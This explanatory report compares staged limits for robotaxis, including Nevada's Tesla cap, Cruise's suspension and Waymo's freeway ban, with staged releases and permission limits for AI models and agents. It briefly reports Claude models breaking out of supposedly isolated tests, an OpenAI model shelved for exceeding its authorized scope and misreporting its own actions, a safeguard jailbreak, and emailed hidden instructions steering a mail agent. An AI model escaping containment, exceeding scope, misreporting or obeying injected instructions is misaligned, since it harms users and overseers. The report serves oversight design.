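The robotaxi orders do not explain the purpose of the cap, but another item on the same agenda may offer a clue. Tevvo, a ride-hailing company with human drivers, requested a limit of 100 drivers for its first two years and paid the application fee for a limit of that size. If robotaxi fees work similarly, the cap may partly be an administrative category that the company chooses.

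Nevada's limit on ordinary taxis has an economic purpose. The taxi companies counted about 3,530 authorized cabs in Clark County and argued that the state restricts them because too many would destabilize the industry and worsen congestion. The three new robotaxi permits allow a total of 7,000 vehicles, about twice the number of authorized cabs. Hartung ruled that state law forbids the Authority from applying the taxi limits to robotaxi companies.

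Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, grew under much lower caps. It started carrying passengers on the Strip in September 2025, with a limit of 65 vehicles and a ban on charging fares. On July 16, 2026, the Authority amended the permit to allow paid rides and raised the limit by 54%, to 100 vehicles. According to Electrek's *Nevada caps Tesla's Vegas 'Robotaxi' fleet at 10*, Zoox was running about 50 cars in August, still below its original limit.

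| Company | Cap in Clark County after August 20 | Driverless experience by then |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 100 | More than 3 million miles in Las Vegas, by its own count |
| Waymo | 1,000 | More than 271 million miles across the US |
| Tesla | 5,000 | About 20 cars in operation at a time across the US |

In its August vote, the Authority gave the largest cap to the company with the smallest driverless fleet of the three. Gioino had suggested before the vote that Tesla started with only ten cars probably because Zoox had a longer record, and that the Authority was using Zoox's gradual growth as a template. The result makes that explanation hard to defend. Zoox may have a lower cap only because it requested fewer vehicles.

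San Francisco has proposed stages with fleet limits that scale with population. In Clark County, which has about 2.4 million residents, they would let a company run about 480 cars in its driverless pilot. Tesla's new cap is slightly higher than the 4,800 cars a company could run in the second commercial stage, which it could enter only after 2 million driverless miles and acceptable rates of crashes and stalls.

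If Tesla put 5,000 cars on the road and each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would travel 250 million miles a year. They would injure about 188 people a year at the average human rate, and about 563 at three times that rate. Ten cars would injure fewer than two people a year even at the higher rate. But Tesla was nowhere near having 5,000 driverless cars ready, and Electrek argued that its software held it back more than any permit did. A later section discusses whether a cap far above what a company can deploy still counts as a limit.

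### The conditions that remain in Las Vegas

The draft order for Tesla's full permit leaves out the Strip boundary, the 45-mile-per-hour restriction and the requirement for human supervision. It allows service anywhere in Clark County within the cars' operational design domain. Tesla needs the Authority's approval before it changes that domain, the mapped area or the operating parameters. It may therefore still have to expand street by street, even though it can add cars freely up to 5,000.

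Before carrying passengers under the full permit, Tesla must provide inspection documents for each vehicle, submit its fares and let the Authority review its app. The commissioners also required all three companies to give first responders an emergency contact available around the clock. The companies must report crashes and get permission from the county's aviation department before serving Harry Reid airport. Clark County has little other say over the service, although its fire department has to deal with any stalled cars.

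The draft order gives Tesla 120 days to meet the conditions, so the deadline would be December 18 if the order took effect on the day of the vote. The 5,000-car cap covers the first 12 months of the permit, but the order does not set a crash rate, stall rate or mileage that Tesla must meet by then. Kristopher Sanchez, who heads the state department that includes the Authority, said he supported the Authority's commitment to reconsider the rules as the companies grow. A regulator that wants to use the first year as a test would have to decide soon what to measure.

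### Comparing the increases

| | Twin-engine airliners | Automated lane keeping | Tesla in Las Vegas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | Engine shutdown rate over at least 250,000 engine-hours, or extensive analysis and testing | Sensor range, driving tests and an audit of the manufacturer | A complete application that meets the legal requirements |
| Increase | 60 to 120 minutes, then 180, then up to 330 | 60 to 130 km/h | 10 to 5,000 cars |
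| Who decided | Aviation regulators, for each aircraft and each airline | Governments by vote, then a national authority for each model | One commissioner for the ten cars, all three for the 5,000 |
| Main conditions that remained | Maintenance rules, fuel reserves, usable diversion airports and monitoring of shutdowns | Divided roads without pedestrians, and a driver ready to take over | Inspections, crash reports and approval for changes to the operating conditions |

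Only the aviation steps followed a published reliability measure. The UN published technical requirements. Meeting them can show that a car is able to stop in time, but not how often it will fail to. Nevada published neither a reliability measure nor a technical standard for choosing the size of the fleet.

Aviation regulators had an easier problem because they had a simple event to count and a large fleet that could collect the data on routes already known to be acceptable. Robotaxi regulators have no single event that works as well, but they could use the events they can count. Csoka's interim order already required Tesla to report every disabled car. At the stall rate that San Francisco's proposal would accept before a company charges fares, Zoox's 3 million miles would have included about 5,000 stops of more than two minutes, which is more than enough to tell whether a company's stall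 rate is rising or falling as its fleet grows.

Increases in limits vary in size as much as the evidence for them does. The FAA doubled its limit in 1985, then raised it by half three years later. If Nevada had let Tesla double its fleet every six months, starting from ten cars, it would have taken nine doublings, or four and a half years, to pass 5,000 cars.

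## What happens when a stage goes wrong?

A regulator that finds a problem during a stage can stop the operator from expanding, withdraw some permissions, or end the service. The table lists the main responses from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Effect on the operator | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Keeps operating but cannot expand | Control over new permits or vehicles |
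| Provisional status | Keeps operating but must improve by set dates | Recent data and a target to compare them with |
| Narrower limits | Stops part of its service, such as freeway trips | Legal power to restrict part of a permit, and vehicles that can follow the new limits at once |
| Demotion | Returns to an earlier stage | Whatever the earlier stage relied on, such as trained safety drivers |
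| Suspension | Stops operating until it fixes the problem | A safe way to take the whole fleet off the road |
| Revocation | Loses its permit | Legal grounds that will survive an appeal |

In California, suspension and revocation differ less than one might expect, because the DMV must lift even a revocation once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem.

China imposed a hold in April 2026, after more than 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stalled in Wuhan on March 31 (The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). The government reportedly stopped issuing new permits, so no company could add robotaxis, start a pilot or enter another city. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage* reported that Baidu also had to suspend its service in Wuhan. Some cities later resumed issuing permits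 after a safety review (AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*). A hold is useful when nobody yet understands a fault, because it stops exposure from growing during the investigation, but it does nothing about the cars already on the road.

The Wuhan outage also shows why a company should test how it would withdraw its fleet, since a hundred cars that stop wherever they are will still be in the way. Under California's 2026 rules, local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of the officials' message (California DMV).

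### Provisional status and demotion

In San Francisco's proposal, a company on provisional status keeps operating while the regulator checks that its record is improving. When the fictional company Omicron failed the collision standard during its pilot, the regulator set a temporary ceiling of around 330 collisions per 100 million miles and lowered it in steps to around 150. Omicron failed the standard again in its second commercial stage, after a cluster of collisions. Its injury rate also rose above the limit for a time. Both rates fell back later that year.

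SFCTA describes no freeze on fleet growth during provisional status. Omicron's monthly mileage rose from 250,000 to more than a million during that second commercial stage. A city that wanted to limit exposure while waiting for better results would have to add a freeze.

Under the proposal, a company demoted in San Francisco from the second commercial stage to the first would have to cut its fleet from as many as 1,700 cars to 340, lower its top speed from 35 to 25 miles per hour and stop running at midday. A company sent back from the driverless pilot to testing could run twice as many cars as before, and at higher speeds, but each would need a safety driver. The proposal sets no numerical threshold for automatic demotion and leaves the decision to the regulator.

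### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its driverless taxi service in San Francisco less than three months after winning full approval for it. On August 10, 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge fares throughout the city at any hour, with no cap on the number of cars. A week later, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire truck, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. The DMV had to ask because the rule then in force, *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* in the California Code of Regulations, provided only for suspending or revoking a deployment permit.

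On the evening of October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The taxi stopped. Cruise later acknowledged that the taxi's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car forward about 20 feet, dragging her along the road. Moving out of traffic is often the safer choice after a minor collision, but here it injured her further.

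Cruise said soon after the crash that it had shared the full video with regulators. But the DMV said Cruise had shown it only part of the video and had not mentioned the dragging, which the department learned about from another agency (Luu).

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm found that Cruise had meant to play the whole video at each meeting, but that connection problems sometimes prevented it (Fortune, 2024). Staff never said aloud that the car had dragged the woman, preferring to let the video "speak for itself". Two people familiar with the video said the dragging was easy to miss (Insurance Journal, *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess*, 2024). Quinn Emanuel criticized Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" but did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead regulators (ITS International, *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath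 of October 2023 collision*).

There are reasons to be careful with that last finding. Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that the firm's report left out GM's internal discussions. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating (IoT World Today, *Cruise Under DOJ Investigation Following Published Report on Self-Driving Taxi Accident*). In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

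The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, and the Public Utilities Commission also suspended its permission (SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024)). Two days after the DMV's decision, Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide. It never again carried passengers without a safety driver, and in December 2024 GM said it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

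### Would smaller steps have saved Cruise?

SFCTA's stages would probably have kept the taxi off that street, because the crash happened downtown, at Fifth and Market, and the proposal keeps driverless cars out of the urban core until the final commercial stage. The speed limits would have made no difference, since the taxi was traveling at less than 20 miles per hour.

A smaller fleet would have exposed fewer people each month, but its software would still have had the fault, and the discovery would have come later. In its recall filing that November, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a Poisson model gives a 61% to 95% chance of reaching SFCTA's 5-million-mile gate without such a crash, so the company would most likely have passed the gate with the fault in place.

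The fault alone did not end the service either. In the recall, Cruise changed how the car behaved after a crash, but persuading regulators to rely on its reports again was much harder. A limit of 50 cars instead of 150 would not have solved that problem, because regulators need honest reports to supervise even a small fleet.

More gradual approval might also have helped by requiring Cruise to present its record before expanding further. After the August vote, Cruise could charge fares everywhere in the city at all hours, so no later stage required such a review. Regulators instead had to act through a request in August and a suspension in October.

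### California's targeted restrictions

Since April 2026, the DMV has been able to restrict a company's fleet size, location, speed or operating weather when a full suspension would go too far. It must normally give 30 days' notice, but if it finds an "imminent hazard", it can act at once. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

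Relaxing a limit is slower, because the company must wait for approval before any car operates under the new terms.

With these powers, the DMV could have ordered Cruise to cut its fleet in August 2023 instead of requesting it. It might still have suspended Cruise's permits that October, since misrepresenting safety information remains a ground for immediate suspension.

### Waymo's freeway restrictions

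Waymo's response to construction-zone failures in 2026 shows how targeted restrictions work. In April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it handled closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and the committee restricted freeway driving again. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, is the source for these dates.

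The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems, its second recall in just over a month (Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026)). The recall was a software update, which Waymo began on June 16 and finished by June 29. Freeway operations began to resume on June 25, and passenger rides returned gradually from late July.

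The fix lasted until November 5, when three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On November 11, the DMV declared an imminent hazard and barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

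To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Its cars still provide more than half a million rides a week on surface streets. Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to either suspend that service too or rely on Waymo to restrict itself.

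Waymo said that the November construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It could also cite its strong overall crash record, but that record contains little information about construction zones, which are a small part of the driving.

### Why cut quickly and expand slowly?

The DMV acted six days after the first November incident, on evidence far too weak to justify an expansion. One argument for acting faster on bad news is that it usually carries more information than good news. Even a city that weighs all the evidence evenly will change its mind faster after an injury than after a month without one. Suppose the city believes that a fleet is either as safe as human drivers, with 75 injuries per 100 million miles, or three times as dangerous. A single injury triples the odds that the fleet is dangerous. It then takes about 730,000 miles without an injury to return the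 odds to where they were, which is ten months of driving for the 17 taxis in the earlier example.

Another argument for pausing is that a city can lift a pause but can't undo an injury. If the taxis are either 90% safer than human drivers or three times as dangerous, a pause breaks even when the chance that they are more dangerous is about 31%, the same as for a tight first limit.

A pause is much easier to justify when people learn something from the investigation. If they find a dangerous fault that would otherwise have taken a month to show up in the injury figures, the pause prevents about six injuries, and the break-even chance falls to about 9%.

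One objection is that a regulator will overreact to chance events, as it can at a gate. A fleet of 1,000 taxis with half the human injury rate would still injure someone about once every three weeks of operation. If the city paused the fleet for a week after each injury, it would be off the road about a quarter of the time, and more dangerous human drivers would replace it.

A regulator can reduce this problem by considering the kind of event that occurred. Three cars that make the same mistake in the same place are strong evidence of a shared fault, especially after seven others made a similar mistake in May, while a single crash in which another driver ran a red light is weak evidence of any fault. The regulator can also fit the restriction to the fault. California closed the freeways to Waymo but left the surface streets open, whereas China's freeze stopped other companies from expanding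 after Baidu's cars stalled. A freeze that broad makes sense only if regulators suspect that the other fleets could fail in the same way.

The more serious objection is that fast cuts give companies a reason to hide incidents. If a company could lose its service over any report, its staff will be tempted to describe incidents vaguely or decide that they don't need reporting. The regulator then loses the data it needs to act quickly.

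Heavier penalties for concealment help only if someone is likely to discover it. The DMV learned from another agency that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian, and video of Waymo's encounter with the highway patrol spread on social media. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue notices when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours (Inside Global Tech). The company may still have the only record of a near miss on an empty street.

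Milder responses may do more to encourage honesty. A company that expects to lose freeway access for two months has less to gain from hiding a problem than one that expects to lose its entire business. Waymo twice restricted its own freeway driving in the spring. A regulator that wants companies to keep doing this should treat a prompt voluntary pause more leniently than one it had to order.

### What an AI developer can withdraw

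An AI developer's options depend on where the model runs. If it runs on servers the developer controls, the developer can use most of the responses in the table. It can stop accepting new users, block certain requests, remove the model's access to a tool, or return everyone to an older version. In April 2025, OpenAI began rolling back an update to its GPT-4o model three days after releasing it, because the update had made the model too flattering.

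A rollback does not undo what the model has already done, such as sending an email or changing a company's code. It can also disrupt businesses that rely on the model, so the developer needs to keep a working older version ready.

Developers cannot recall released weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Someone posted them publicly about a week later, and Meta's takedown requests could not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

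Waymo could update every affected car in two weeks because it owned them all. A developer that releases weights can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it, and it usually can't see how people are using the old one. So the strongest evidence of safety has to come before the release. A developer can gather some of that evidence by hosting the model first, while it can still switch the model off.

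## How are AI models and agents released in stages?

In 2019, OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in four steps. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to mass-produce spam and fake news, so in February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May and August. OpenAI published the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. It could have stopped after any step, but had no way to recall the versions already published.

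Anthropic and OpenAI now keep the weights of their most capable models private, which lets them combine several limits and tighten them after release. They can restrict who uses a model, which capabilities are switched on, which tools and accounts an agent may use, and how long it works unsupervised. They can also require human approval for certain actions. Customers set some of these limits. OpenAI lets businesses choose the tools, data and actions available to the agents they build in ChatGPT, and require an agent to ask before it edits a spreadsheet or sends an email.

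The limits depend on each other. An agent that can read a mailbox but can't send anything is unable to leak a message to a stranger, though it may misunderstand one. If its owner also lets it send email without approval, a stranger could email it hidden instructions to forward the mailbox's contents.

### One model under two sets of limits

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is generally available, while organizations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Fable's safeguards use classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request, an older, less capable model usually answers it. This model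 is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 for biology requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Anthropic's engineers used the model first, for tasks such as large software migrations. Internal use involves few people, but they may give a model access to valuable code and powerful tools. The risk can also extend outside the company, since Claude models have broken into outside systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated.

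Access to earlier models of this class widened over about two months. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted program for cyber defenders, started with about 50 partners, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model | Limits on cybersecurity and biology |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 Glasswing partners, as Mythos Preview | Access only for selected defenders and software providers |
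| Early June | About 150 more organizations, as Anthropic expanded the program | The same |
| June 9 | The public, as Fable 5 | A weaker model answers flagged requests |
| June 9 | Glasswing partners, as Mythos 5 | Cybersecurity safeguards lifted |
| November 9 | The public, as Fable 5.2 | A weaker model answers many flagged requests |
| November 9 | Approved organizations, as Mythos 5.2 | Safeguards adjusted for cybersecurity or life sciences work |

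Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic made the public release less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. In April, the company had said it hoped to offer the same level of capability to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In its June announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it judged that they could.

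It made sense to base that decision on the safeguards, because good conduct by the Glasswing partners would have shown little about how the public would use the model. Anthropic had chosen organizations that were unlikely to misuse it. If one person in 100,000 would use the model for a serious crime, the chance of finding any such person among 5,000 partner employees with access would be only about 5%. Among 10 million members of the public, there would be about 100.

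The tests of the safeguards were more relevant, but they left room for doubt. In a bug bounty, outsiders searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards for many kinds of request. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a success is consistent with one success every 333 hours. At that rate, a thousand equally skilled people each trying for an hour a day would find three a day.

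Anthropic thinks completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a bypass of the safeguards within weeks of the launch prompted US export controls and a suspension of both models, which returned with a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

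The safeguards also affect people with harmless requests. Anthropic said they would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but at first it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious and the classifiers flag 4% of all sessions. Even if they catch every malicious one, about 399 of every 400 flagged sessions are harmless. Anthropic accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner. It has since been loosening what was in effect a tight limit on subject matter, by changing the biology safeguards to reduce false alarms.

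### OpenAI's access tiers for cybersecurity

OpenAI opened its restricted cybersecurity program earlier and to more people. In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company said it expected to adapt the program as it learned from early participants. By April 2026 it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, if they passed verification. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do toward checking who uses them. Anthropic has since moved in the same direction by letting organizations apply for access to Mythos.

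In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers of approved access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table shows their terms, as listed on OpenAI's help page in late November, and test results from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Ordinary users | Approved individuals and organizations | Approved businesses |
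| Typical work | Secure coding and patching | Malware analysis and incident response | Authorized attacks on systems to find weaknesses |
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (newer) | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval required |
| Advanced cybersecurity requests completed in August | 1.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 2.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 95.0% (GPT-5.6-Cyber) |

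The steps are very unequal. Blue removes the external filters, but the model still refuses nearly all the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, such as those for ways to bypass a login. Red adds a model trained to refuse less. A company's clean record on Blue is therefore weak evidence of how it would use Red. OpenAI doesn't list such a record among its criteria. It considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could help improve cybersecurity.

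OpenAI also doesn't automatically extend an old permission to a stronger model. A Blue user who gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol still faces the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Vetting can't stop a thief who takes over an approved account, so OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys since September. Because vetting also can't stop a model from exceeding its instructions, OpenAI recommends running the work in isolated environments, monitoring the agent and specifying which systems it may access.

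### A permission ladder for agents

A company can also gradually give an agent more power to act while keeping the same users and model. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* describes four steps for automated workflows in software projects. Suppose a project wants an AI agent to find and close duplicate bug reports.

1. In report-only mode, the agent lists the duplicates it has found, and people close them.
2. In staged mode, the agent proposes each change, such as closing report 412 as a duplicate of report 305. The project's maintainers review the proposals, and nothing changes in the live project.
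3. In shadow evaluation, the agent really does close reports, but in a disposable copy of the project.
4. In live operation, the agent closes reports in the project itself.

Staged mode tests the agent's judgment by previewing its actions. Because a preview doesn't change anything, it could miss other problems. For example, two copies of the agent running at once might each close the report that the other had kept, or the agent might have permission to edit a different project. Shadow evaluation checks for these problems by testing whether the agent's actions work as intended. Where poor judgment is the main risk, GitHub considers staged mode enough on its own.

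GitHub advises teams to save each prediction when the agent makes it, since reconstructing it later from logs is unreliable. Teams should also record whether each later correction came from a person or another program. Otherwise they might count the other program's mistake as evidence against the agent.

GitHub's guide doesn't specify how many good proposals justify moving up a step. If maintainers check 300 proposals and find no mistakes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the error rate. At that rate, an agent that closes 1,000 reports a month would close ten wrongly. That may be acceptable for bug reports, which anyone can reopen, but not for payments or deleted files. The team could let the agent act alone on reversible tasks and keep human approval for the rest.

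### How much autonomy do users grant?

Individual users often relax these limits without a formal review. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. According to The Decoder, new users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The share is more than 40% for users with at least 750 sessions, according to *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of the study.

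Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for people who have used it about ten times. They may have switched from approving each step in advance to watching for problems. The median uninterrupted turn still lasts only about 45 seconds, but the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

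The increase in autonomy doesn't show that the agent is reliable enough to justify it. Anthropic acknowledges, in text reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may just be adjusting the default settings to suit their preferences. People who dislike the agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group.

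Some users may turn off approval because they are tired of it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve every action stop paying close attention. For these users, approval was already a weak limit before they turned it off. To find out whether users are granting too much autonomy, a developer would need to compare how often the agent causes harm with and without approval.

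Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people nearly five hours. This time horizon is only loosely comparable to a 45-minute turn, because it measures human working time, not how long the agent runs. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to leave an agent unsupervised if its failures could do serious harm.

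### Was the Dots rollout a safety stage?

Dots are OpenAI's always-on personal agents, which can browse the web, send email and work through a user's connected accounts. When Dots launched on September 29, they were for adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans, Pro users in most of Europe had to wait, and large organizations had to switch the feature on themselves (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). Dent (2026), in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*, reported a trial on the $20-a-month Plus plan in November. On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers generally and to Europe.

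Some of the limits on Dots clearly concern safety. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that when an agent does background research without being asked, it is limited to read-only tools. Follow-up actions go through separate checks, purchases need the user's approval, and users must change passwords themselves.

The restriction to expensive plans looks mainly commercial. In *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited launch would help the company and its users learn how people use them. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an OpenAI executive said wider access would require a breakthrough in efficiency. A month later, OpenAI attributed the December expansion to greater efficiency and the European delay to regulatory approvals.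 The company also said it had made Dots more reliable by working with Pro users. That work may have made Dots safer too, but none of these explanations included a safety threshold.

Companies have staged releases because of limited capacity. BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High* describes how heavy use by Pro subscribers delayed an earlier OpenAI agent's release to cheaper plans. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from subscriptions after two weeks and restore it once Anthropic had enough capacity. It restricted Mythos 5 the same day, but for safety reasons.

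A high price reduces exposure, but it selects customers for their ability to pay rather than their caution. Daybreak, by contrast, doesn't guarantee approval to customers who buy a subscription or sign a contract.

OpenAI has held back other releases for safety reasons. In August it postponed its Astra model after testing revealed critical hacking abilities (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*). On September 28, the day before it launched Dots, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorized scope and one of reporting its own actions.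 OpenAI had expected to add it to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, the following month.

Similar evidence could show whether safety concerns also limited the release of Dots. OpenAI could publish the results it required before expanding access, the rate of unauthorized actions among Pro users, and who could have refused the expansion. The most convincing evidence would be a period when OpenAI had enough computing power to serve Plus subscribers but kept them waiting because the agents were making too many mistakes.

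Even a good record among Pro users would only partly apply to the December release. Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra, but in November OpenAI began sending some tasks to cheaper models. In December the agents became able to sign in to websites with a password manager and, for Plus users in the United States, to make purchases with the user's approval. If problems increase, OpenAI will have to work out whether the new users, models or permissions caused the increase. Dots will be on by default for large organizations from January 13.

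### How AI differs from vehicles

Injuries per mile is an imperfect safety measure for driverless cars, but AI has no agreed unit like the mile. Counting turns in Claude Code would give the same weight to a 45-second edit and 45 minutes of unsupervised work. Counting actions has a similar problem, because reading a file and deleting a database would each count as one action. For agents, it may work better to count risky actions, such as payments or deletions, and calculate a separate error rate for each type.

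Harm from AI models is also harder to count. A car crash usually leaves physical evidence at the scene, while someone who gets help from a model may not act on that help until months later. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for traffic on its Mythos-class models to detect attacks spread over many requests. It deletes almost all of the data after that period, so if an attack comes to light two months after the relevant conversation, the record may be gone.

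AI developers also have to prevent two kinds of harm. An agent may do something its user didn't want, such as deleting the wrong files, much as a car may misread a road. It may also do what a criminal asks. Training an agent to stay within its instructions helps only with the first problem, and checking users' identities helps only with the second.

A software release can also expand much faster than a fleet of cars. In October, OpenAI started rolling out GPT-6 in ChatGPT to paying users worldwide and extended it to free users the next day. A large launch can reveal common faults within hours. If 10 million people use a model for a day and none encounters a particular visible fault, the rule of three puts its rate below about one in 3.3 million user-days. But a day of use can't reveal harm that takes longer to appear.

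Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 users and doubles the number every day, passing 10 million in two weeks. If a fault takes a week to cause noticeable harm, the number of users will have grown 128-fold by the time the first reports arrive. Waiting two weeks before each doubling would leave time for those reports, but passing 10 million users would then take 28 weeks.

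## When does changing a limit amount to removing it?

Suppose the city in the delivery-robot example raises its cap from ten robots to 10,000, and the company can build only ten a month. The company would need about 83 years to reach the new cap, so the city has in effect removed the limit, even if it calls the change an increase.

Most changes are harder to classify. Five questions help:

1. Would the new limit stop the operator from doing anything it could and would otherwise do before the next review?
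2. Does the limit still serve its original purpose?
3. Does anyone still measure what the limit restricts, and act on violations?
4. Can the decision-maker bring back the old limit, both in law and in practice?
5. Would the reasons for this change justify any further increase too?

A change removes a limit if the new limit stops nothing or nobody enforces it. If the new limit still restricts the system but no longer serves the original purpose, the decision-maker has replaced one limit with another and should defend the new one on its merits. The questions about reversal and further increases help identify future risks. For example, an engine shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours justifies letting a twin-engine airliner fly 180 minutes from an airport but not 330, whereas the argument that nothing has gone wrong so far would justify any limit.

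| Change | Does it still bind? | Does anyone measure and enforce it? | Can the city reverse it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap raised above anything the company can build | No | Possibly, but there is nothing to enforce | Yes, until the fleet grows | Removal in effect |
| Number replaced by "as appropriate" | Only if someone other than the operator decides | With difficulty | Yes | Removal if the operator decides |
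| Cap that doubles each quarter unless someone objects | At first | Only if someone reads the reports | Less easily each quarter | Adjustment that turns into removal |
| Limit that nobody measures any more | Only on operators who choose to comply | No | Yes, if the city can restart the measurement | Removal in effect |
| Ban replaced by permits | Yes, through the permit conditions | Yes | Yes, but slowly | The ban ends and a looser limit replaces it |

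### Caps that never bind

Whether a cap binds depends on how fast the operator can grow and when the next review is due. The robot company starts with ten robots and builds ten a month, so it could have 70 after six months. A cap of 50 would bind in the fourth month. A cap of 100 would not bind during this stage but could during the next. A cap of 1,000 would not bind for more than eight years. Similarly, Nevada's 12-month allowance of 5,000 cars limits Tesla only if Tesla could deploy that many within the year.

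A high cap can still be useful as a backstop if growth might suddenly speed up. For example, the robot company could buy a rival that has a warehouse full of robots. An AI product could go from 10,000 users to 10 million within weeks, so a cap that seems far too high to restrict a vehicle fleet might soon limit software.

The city may also be relying on other limits, such as the list of permitted streets, to keep the risk down. If so, it would do better to drop the fleet cap openly, because residents who see a cap in the permit may assume that it protects them.

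### Replacing a number with "as appropriate"

Suppose the permit requires one human supervisor for every ten robots, and the city changes this to "appropriate supervision". An inspector who finds one person watching 50 robots could have proved a violation of the old rule by counting, but now has to argue that this supervision is not appropriate.

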